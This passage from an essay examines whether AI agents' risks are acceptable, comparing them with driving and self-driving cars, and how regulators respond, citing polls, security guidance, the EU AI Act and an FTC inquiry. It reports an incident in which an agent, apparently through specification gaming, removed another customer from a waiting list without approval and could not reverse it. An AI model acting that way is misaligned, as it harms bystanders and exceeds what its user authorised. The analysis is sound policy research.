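In the 2013 survey by Fox-Glassman and Weber, participants thought motor vehicles would have to be several times safer to be acceptable. The table shows risk adjustment factors for motor vehicles and some other hazards, separately for participants who rated risks first and those who rated benefits first.

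| | Perceived risk | Factor (risk raters) | Factor (benefit raters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Motorcycles | 48 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Railroads | 35 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Participants thought nuclear power was riskier than motor vehicles but asked for a much smaller improvement. Of the 30 hazards, only police work and skiing had higher factors than motor vehicles in either group. If these answers are right, anyone who defends agents by comparing them with cars is using one of the least acceptable risks on the list as the standard.

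People may have given motorcycles a lower factor than motor vehicles because riders choose them more freely. On the scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary), motorcycles scored 1.8 and motor vehicles 3.0. But skiing scored 1.6 and had a higher factor than motor vehicles, so voluntariness can't be the whole explanation.

The exact factors are not very reliable, because with only 75 participants a few extreme answers could have raised the averages. Participants also disagreed a lot. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement on the factors was 0.21 among those who rated risks and 0.28 among those who rated benefits. The instructions may also have influenced the answers, since they mentioned lower speed limits as an example of a safety measure for cars that has a drawback. Still, motor vehicles had the third-highest factor in both groups, which would be unlikely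 if the answers were mostly noise.

The argument can survive a stricter standard for cars. If driving would have to be 7.9 times safer to be acceptable, the acceptable cost falls from $1,770 to about $220 a year. With a factor of 4.7, it falls to about $380. The assumed agent, at $50, is still below both. But the margin has shrunk from 35 times to between 4 and 8 times, and an agent that did 5,000 tasks a year would exceed $220. (This is a rough conversion, because participants were judging risk as they perceived it, and their perceptions may not have matched the official death rate.)

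People's driving is also poor evidence that they have weighed the danger. According to NHTSA, the American death rate rose from 1.11 per 100 million miles in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, then fell to 1.10 in 2025. Most Americans probably never knew that the rate had changed, so their driving doesn't show that they were willing to accept about a quarter more danger in 2021 than in 2019. In 2025, the rate was also nearly three times as high in New Mexico (1.59) as in Massachusetts (0.57), which is unlikely to mean that New Mexicans are willing to accept nearly three times the risk.

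The government doesn't treat the present level of danger as good enough either. When NHTSA announced the near-record low rate for early 2026, it also described a new safety program and promised to keep working "with a sense of urgency". People tolerate the danger of cars while they and their government try to reduce it. If people tolerated agents on the same terms, they could still demand that companies make them safer.

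### Accepting the trip

People who accept the danger of driving accept it as part of getting somewhere. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between courses of action, which have risks among their consequences, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take a greater risk to pass a slow car because it saves time. The same driver may put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is little trouble and avoids the drunk drivers. Neither decision reveals a fixed level of risk that the driver would accept from anything else.

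For this reason, Fischhoff thinks it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk". He notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive calls a risk "tolerable" if people accept it until they can find a better tradeoff. Driving fits this definition well, since a commuter with no bus may put up with the car this year and take the train once somebody builds a line.

For a user deciding whether to hand over an expense report, the alternatives are doing it by hand, paying an assistant, or leaving it undone, not driving. The assumed agent has an expected cost of 5 cents per task, which someone who values their time at $20 an hour would recover by saving nine seconds. The agent could therefore easily be worth using, whatever the risks of driving. But if the user makes such mistakes only once in 50,000 tasks, doing the report by hand has an expected cost of one cent. An agent that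 saves only five seconds, worth about 3 cents, would then not be worth using, even if it is much safer than a car.

This reasoning also shows why a benefit to the user isn't enough to justify the agent to other people. Fischhoff proposes that a technology's risk is acceptable to society only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member. He contrasts this with adding up costs and benefits across society, which can justify a technology that makes some people miserable as long as others gain more. Defenders of that method often reply that the winners could compensate the losers. But the winners need not do so, and people who expect to lose repeatedly have good reason to want compensation each time.

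This standard is hard to meet for a friend whose messages the agent reads. Suppose the agent exposes the friend to an expected loss of $1 a year and saves the user $1,000 worth of time. The net benefit is large, but the friend only loses. The user could compensate the friend, perhaps by replying faster or by keeping the agent out of personal messages. This compensation need not be money, because Fischhoff allows for non-economic benefits such as peace of mind.

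A technology that failed Fischhoff's test wouldn't be blocked automatically, but it would have to offer better tradeoffs to the people it affects or show why it deserves an exception. If one uncompensated loser were enough to block a technology, very little would be allowed, because nearly all technologies, including cars, harm someone who gains nothing from them. Opponents of a technology that passed the test would face a greater burden of proof. Fischhoff also admits that nobody could interview every affected person, so regulators would need general evidence about the tradeoffs most people accept.

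Even with those allowances, the test undermines the argument from driving. A driver faces the danger of cars but also benefits from them. The friend gets no comparable benefit from the agent, so driving a car doesn't show that they should accept the agent.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a cleaner comparison because they offer the same benefit as ordinary cars and can kill people in the same ways, but a computer does the driving. If people judged a risk only by its size, they would accept a self-driving car as soon as it was as safe as a human driver.

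Liu, Yang and Xu tested this in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) by asking 499 people whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven cars and others judged self-driving ones. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of each group accepted, and concluded that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents hoped for traffic risk about 100 times lower than it was at the time.

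Drivers tend to be optimistic about their own skill, which may explain these results without any special prejudice against machines. Someone who believes they are four times as safe as the average driver would need a self-driving car to be four times as safe as average just to match their own driving, as they see it. If such optimism explains the whole result, people hold the computer to the same standard as themselves but misjudge their own safety. Users of agents could reason similarly if they think that they, unlike other people, never send an email to the wrong person.

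The first large safety records suggest that robotaxis (self-driving taxis) may meet the lower of the two standards. A 2025 study by researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. They estimated that the taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That is nearly seven times as safe, but far short of 100 times. The estimate is based on only a handful of serious crashes, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

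The record was too short to support strong conclusions about deaths alone. At the average American death rate, 56.7 million miles of driving would result in 0.6 deaths. A company would need about 270 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate than average traffic. The everyday failures of agents are much easier to measure. If failures are independent, 30,000 tasks without a loss would give the same confidence that the loss rate was below 1 in 10,000. But if failures share a cause, those tasks could amount to a single test.

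Despite the safety record, 61% of American drivers told AAA, the motoring club, in early 2025 that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. The year before, the figures were 66% and 9%. Yet by early 2025 Waymo was already selling more than 200,000 rides a week. Its passengers were probably less afraid to begin with, but a technology can evidently attract many customers while most drivers are afraid of it.

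The poll doesn't show why people were afraid. Some may never have heard of the safety record, some may have distrusted figures from the company that makes the cars, and some may have believed the figures but still disliked having no control. Hearing that robotaxis crash less often would reassure only the first group.

The factor of four to five may not apply directly to agents. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, only ten of which covered self-driving vehicles. They found that attitudes depended heavily on what the AI was for. People were more supportive when they thought it added to human abilities and more skeptical when they thought it replaced human judgment or threatened people's rights. People might therefore hold an agent that drafts emails to a lower standard than a robotaxi, and one that sends emails by itself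 to a higher standard.

If people did apply the same factors to agents, the assumed agent's $50 would be well below a fifth of the cost of driving ($354) but above a hundredth of it ($18). So even people who accept the comparison with cars could disagree about whether the agent is safe enough, depending on how much safer than a car they think it should be.

### What a comparison can do

Comparisons help people who can't make sense of small numbers. *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, a guide to explaining risk, points out that most people know how long three feet is but not how large a lifetime risk of 0.047 is. A user who hears that an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks may not know whether to worry. Learning that the expected cost is about a thirty-fifth that of driving gives them some sense of scale.

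Slovic doubts that such comparisons are very satisfactory even for that purpose. In *Perception of risk*, he writes that they do not logically imply that a risk is acceptable or unacceptable. His example is the statement that living near a nuclear power plant for a year is as risky as driving an extra three miles, which to many people leaves out important differences between reactors and cars. Someone could accept that the two risks are equal and still oppose the reactor without contradicting themselves.

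Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, offers a checklist for people who want to use comparisons. The comparison between cars and agents does badly on it:

- Are the data about both risks reliable? The data for cars are, but the agent's failure rate is an assumption.
- Is the comparison risk less likely to cause outrage, for example because it is voluntary or familiar? Cars are certainly more familiar than agents.
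- Does the speaker also mention risks smaller than the one under discussion? The argument from driving mentions only a larger one.
- Is the speaker trying to settle whether the risk is acceptable? That is the whole purpose of the argument, and Sandman doesn't consider acceptability a technical question.

A company could do better by comparing its agent with what people might use instead. It could publish error rates for its agent, a rival's agent, and people doing the same paperwork by hand, including the cases where its own agent did worse. This would help people choose among them and would be harder to dismiss as a debating trick.

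Experts have had trouble predicting which comparisons people will find reasonable. Covello, Sandman and Slovic wrote a guide for managers of chemical plants that ranked types of comparison from most to least acceptable. Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested the ranking in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) by showing 14 of the guide's examples to four groups of people. They found no correlation between the guide's predictions and how acceptable people judged the examples to be. The study didn't measure whether the examples changed people's minds about the plant, so a comparison that people disliked could still have persuaded them.

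Researchers could test whether the comparison with driving makes people more tolerant of agents. One group would read the agent's failure rate, a second would also read the comparison, and a third would read the comparison followed by a critic's reply. Everyone would then estimate the agent's yearly cost, say whether the risk was acceptable, and decide whether to connect the agent to their email. If the comparison improved only the estimates, people would have learned the size of the risk without becoming more tolerant of it. If more people connected their email, but only when no critic replied, companies could expect the effect to fade once critics responded publicly.

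The comparison can also expose inconsistency, though in fewer people than its supporters might hope. Someone who refuses to use an agent because they never take avoidable risks, but drives across town for lunch, doesn't follow their own rule and needs a different reason for refusing. Someone who refuses because a single flaw could expose everyone's messages at once is consistent, since an ordinary car crash doesn't spread to every other car. A friend who objects to an agent reading their messages without permission can also drive to work every day without contradiction, because their objection is about consent rather than the size of the risk.

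## Will regulators judge agents as the public does?

People who don't want a friend's agent reading their messages can't switch it off, but a government could require the friend to ask permission first. Whether governments adopt rules like this depends partly on how officials judge the risk.

On the expert account, regulators follow specialists' estimates of harm. Specialists work out how often agents delete files or leak data, and officials set limits where the expected loss justifies the cost, giving weight to public fear only if it is accurate.

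According to the public-pressure account, public concern reaches regulators through elections, the press and complaints. Complaints alone could distort an agency's priorities, because people notice when an agent deletes a folder but may never learn that it leaked their address. An agency might receive thousands of complaints about deletions and none about leaks, even if leaks do more damage. If this account is right, whatever makes the public fear agents should also influence the rules.

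### Why governments treat the same risk differently

Regulators rarely rely on expert estimates alone. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of pesticides in drinking water. The United States sets a limit for each pesticide based on evidence of its toxicity and the limit's costs and benefits. The European Union allows at most 0.1 micrograms per liter of almost any approved pesticide, as a practical substitute for zero. The American method is close to the expert account. The European limit doesn't fit that account because it is the same for strong and weak poisons, but that doesn't prove that the public demanded it.

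Clahsen and colleagues review eight theories that could explain such differences, some of which complicate the expert account. Experts can interpret the same evidence differently, as they do on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. They can also agree about the evidence but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scientists who advise governments on electromagnetic fields, for example, disagreed about whether further precautions were necessary. In either case, the advice officials receive depends on which experts they ask. A researcher who builds agents and a specialist who breaks into them could recommend opposite policies.

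Other theories are closer to the public-pressure account. One concerns how the press and public institutions magnify or dampen the reaction to an event. Another concerns coalitions of officials, campaigners and companies that compete for years to shape policy. The review offers these explanations without testing them, and several could fit the same country's rules.

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999) tested the question on real decisions by comparing how strictly the US Environmental Protection Agency cleaned up hazardous waste sites with the estimated cancer risks. Political factors and common errors in judging risk both influenced the agency's decisions. That favors the public-pressure account, but the pressure may be weaker for agents, because people whose emails an agent has read live all over the world and mostly don't know that it happened, while neighbors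 of a waste site share a worry and a representative in Congress.

### AI experts are not regulators

AI experts and the public see AI differently. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. As in the team's German survey, each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios. On the whole, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive than the public did.

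The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when they judged a scenario overall. So an expert and a layperson could agree on how risky and how useful an agent is and still disagree about whether it is a good thing, and better information wouldn't remove that disagreement.

Experts and the public had similar views of AI that makes medical diagnoses and of AI used by criminals, but differed more on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. Comparisons of single scenarios are less certain than the overall pattern because only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 235 members of the public. If the experts' ratings typically differed from their average by 50 points on a scale from −100 to 100, the expert average for one scenario would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

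Regulators who thought like these experts would presumably be more lenient than the public. But officials could be stricter than AI researchers even if they believed exactly the same things about the risk, because their incentives differ. A researcher's career may benefit if people use AI widely, while an official has to apply a statute, defend the decision in court and take the blame after an accident, with little credit for a useful product that reached the market early.

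No published survey seems to have put these scenarios to the officials who regulate AI. Comparisons from other fields are a poor substitute because the gap between experts and the public varies with the hazard. Brauner and colleagues cite a nanotechnology study of 375 laypeople and 46 experts in which the differences between the groups reflected values as well as knowledge. But experts and people in high-risk areas often agree about hurricanes. Brauner and colleagues also cite interviews with 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts, in which both groups widely supported human oversight of AI, especially when the stakes are high. If officials share that view, they and the public could want similar rules about control even if they disagree about the danger.

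A survey of officials should ask how risky they think an agent is and, separately, what their agency should do about it. An official might think an agent is harmless but support a rule because the law requires one, or think it is dangerous but have no legal power to act.

### What the public asks for

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and only 8% thought too slowly.

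*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important, so these answers don't show what they would give up for human control.

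The September CBS News poll that found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a March poll of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Those who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want restrictions. Unemployment isn't one of the four characteristics, so some of the demand for rules is probably unrelated to them.

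Other surveys asked directly whether the government was doing enough. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little and 8% thought it had done too much. Even among Republicans, 53% answered "too little".

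All these polls concern AI in general. A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take over may want AI slowed down but have no opinion about software that fills in forms. Rutgers reports that Americans are much less comfortable with AI that makes decisions about them than with AI they use, a distinction that is more relevant to agents. The same agent can be a tool for its user while making decisions about a stranger whose email it sorts.

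This concern has had little visible effect on the president's position on the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage, and that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled AI. Elections may not convey the concern to the government well either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A voter who wants AI slowed but trusts neither party has no reason to switch parties over the issue.

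This counts against a simple version of the public-pressure account. It doesn't support the expert account either, because fear of falling behind China isn't an estimate of how much harm AI will do.

### What the security agencies advise

The most detailed official advice on agents comes from cybersecurity agencies. On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for governments, industry, and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

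In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six agencies tell organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A government office that followed this advice could let an agent format a public report but not handle tax records. The agencies also say organizations should introduce agents gradually, monitor them continuously and keep people overseeing them.

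The agencies give several reasons. Their list of possible harms, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, includes lost productivity, interrupted services and privacy breaches. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, they say these harms are hard to predict because an agent may gain more access than anyone intended or behave in ways nobody designed. It may also be unclear who is accountable. The more freedom an agent has, the more damage a design flaw or a wrong setting can do.

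These reasons cover three of the four characteristics. Unexpected behavior concerns control, and critical systems concern the scale of harm. Novelty comes in when the agencies advise caution "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but they do so because nobody can yet test agents well, not simply because agents are new. By this reasoning, an agent that had been on sale for ten years would deserve no more trust if nobody had found a way to test it. None of the reasons concerns consent, and accountability isn't among the four characteristics.

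The agencies also tell organizations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. TinyFish, a start-up that sells AI web agents to businesses, interprets this as advice to plan for recovery instead of correctness. The classic psychometric surveys hardly measure whether people can undo a harm, so they give no particular reason to expect this advice. Anyone trying to reduce expected losses would give it, because losing a file does little harm if the company can restore it in a minute.

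The guidance also shows that not all experts are relaxed about AI. The academics in Brauner and colleagues' survey saw less risk than the public did, but these security specialists recommend much tighter limits than many programmers accept on their own computers.

### A place on a waiting list

In August, the Australian agency extended its advice to individuals after an agent reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports that the removal accomplished what the user had asked for, but that the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it.

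The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the incident as a case of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with what the user meant. It advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions.

The official reason is loss of control, but the person who lost their place on the waiting list had never agreed to deal with an agent. An approval prompt would have protected them only if the user had read it and cared about that person. Advice to users therefore protects strangers less than a rule for the companies that keep waiting lists, such as one requiring them to confirm a cancellation with the customer who holds the place.

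The response was large compared with the direct harm, as expected after a signal event. But the agency had published the same concerns in May, so the incident may have prompted it to repeat them without changing its mind.

### Standards meant to increase adoption

Another US agency, NIST, which sets technical standards, was concerned instead that people and companies might adopt agents too slowly if they doubted agents' reliability or if agents couldn't work with other systems. In February, its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* introduced a program to encourage industry-led standards for agents, develop open protocols and support research on agents' security and identity.

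NIST cares about public perception because distrust would hold back a technology it wants to spread. Neither account describes this well. Officials who follow public fear would normally restrict the product, whereas NIST hopes that good standards will make people less afraid. Some of these standards could still satisfy worried people, for instance by letting a website verify which agent is acting and who authorized it.

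NIST also wants to secure American dominance in the technology. National competitiveness isn't one of the four characteristics, and fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll called competing with China a high priority.

US government agencies differ in how they approach agents. CISA, which is responsible for preventing break-ins, tells organizations to restrict agents, while NIST, which is responsible for standards, wants people to adopt them with confidence. The two positions are compatible, since secure agents would be easier to adopt, but an agency's mission seems to predict its emphasis better than any characteristic of the risk does.

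### Older laws that apply to agents

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents, but it can apply to them because its definition of an AI system covers software with varying degrees of autonomy. The Act classifies systems largely by what people use them for. An agent that sorts a family's receipts would face few requirements, while one that screens job applicants could count as high-risk.

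The Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. Because people often miss an agent's errors, this requirement reflects a more realistic idea of control than a stop button alone. The stated purpose of this control is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, though the rights fall outside the four characteristics.

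The EU's data-protection law comes closer to the question of consent. An employer who lets an agent read customers' emails needs a legal basis, and consent is one of several. But the law exempts purely personal or household activities, so a user who lets an agent read a friend's messages at home may not have to ask the friend. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the agent, so the friend's best legal protection may be against a company they have no dealings with. The EU adopted the law in 2016, too early for it to be a response to public fear of computer agents.

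The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The inquiry concerns the companies' conduct and isn't limited to agents.

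The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Unfairness and deception have different tests, and deception depends on what a company led its customers to believe. A company could break the law by advertising a fairly safe agent as perfectly safe, yet comply with the law if it described a riskier agent honestly. None of the four characteristics covers honesty, though honesty matters a good deal on the view that people judge a technology by how much they trust its maker.

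Under a test Congress wrote into law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Avoidability is very close to controllability. If an agent deletes files despite sensible settings, users could hardly have avoided the loss. If they had switched off every protection after a clear warning, the company would have a better defense. Benefits also count, as they did for Starr. The test shows that lawmakers already cared whether people could avoid a harm, but it predates these agents, so it isn't evidence that lawmakers feared them.

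### Fitting the reasons to the theory

Nearly every official reason for these measures also fits the expert account, so finding control, scale and novelty in them is not enough to conclude that regulators judge agents as the psychometric studies predict.

| Official reason | As one of the four characteristics | As an estimate of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents may behave unexpectedly | Low controllability | Accidents will happen more often than planned |
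| Nobody can test agents well yet | Unfamiliarity | There is too little evidence for a low estimate |
| Agents shouldn't have free access to critical systems | Catastrophic potential | A failure there would cost more |
| An agent took a step that it couldn't reverse | Low controllability | Nobody can repair the damage cheaply |
| Consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury | Low controllability | Care by users won't reduce the losses |

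An agency's official reasons for a decision may also leave out the real ones. If it acted because of angry newspaper articles, it would probably still justify the decision in technical language, since a court or a minister would expect evidence.

The measures give the psychometric prediction only weak support. Control comes up repeatedly, as it does in the polls, but officials could have concluded that it matters from accident reports alone. Voluntariness has the least support, because the agencies that wrote specifically about agents didn't give lack of consent as a reason. Accountability, honesty and competition with China also matter to officials, but they aren't among the four factors.

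Slovic and colleagues found that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread. This finding concerns what the public wants from regulators, not what regulators do, so it doesn't show whether regulators will judge agents as the public does.

A fairer test would use cases where the accounts predict different decisions. Suppose one agent asks for approval before every action but loses five files in 10,000 tasks, because users click "allow" without reading. Another never asks but keeps backups, and loses one file in the same number of tasks. Officials who follow estimates of harm should be stricter with the first agent, while those who share or respond to the public's wish for control should be stricter with the second. Researchers could put this choice to officials and members of the public, and vary whether the officials have just read a newspaper story about an agent that acted without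 permission.

Researchers could also test the written reasons more carefully by publishing their predictions before an agency issues its next rule, then giving the rule to readers who don't know the theory. Each reader would separately sort the reasons under headings that included the four characteristics as well as accountability, honesty, rights and national security. If readers often put the same reason under different headings, the headings would be too vague for the official reasons to count as evidence for either account.
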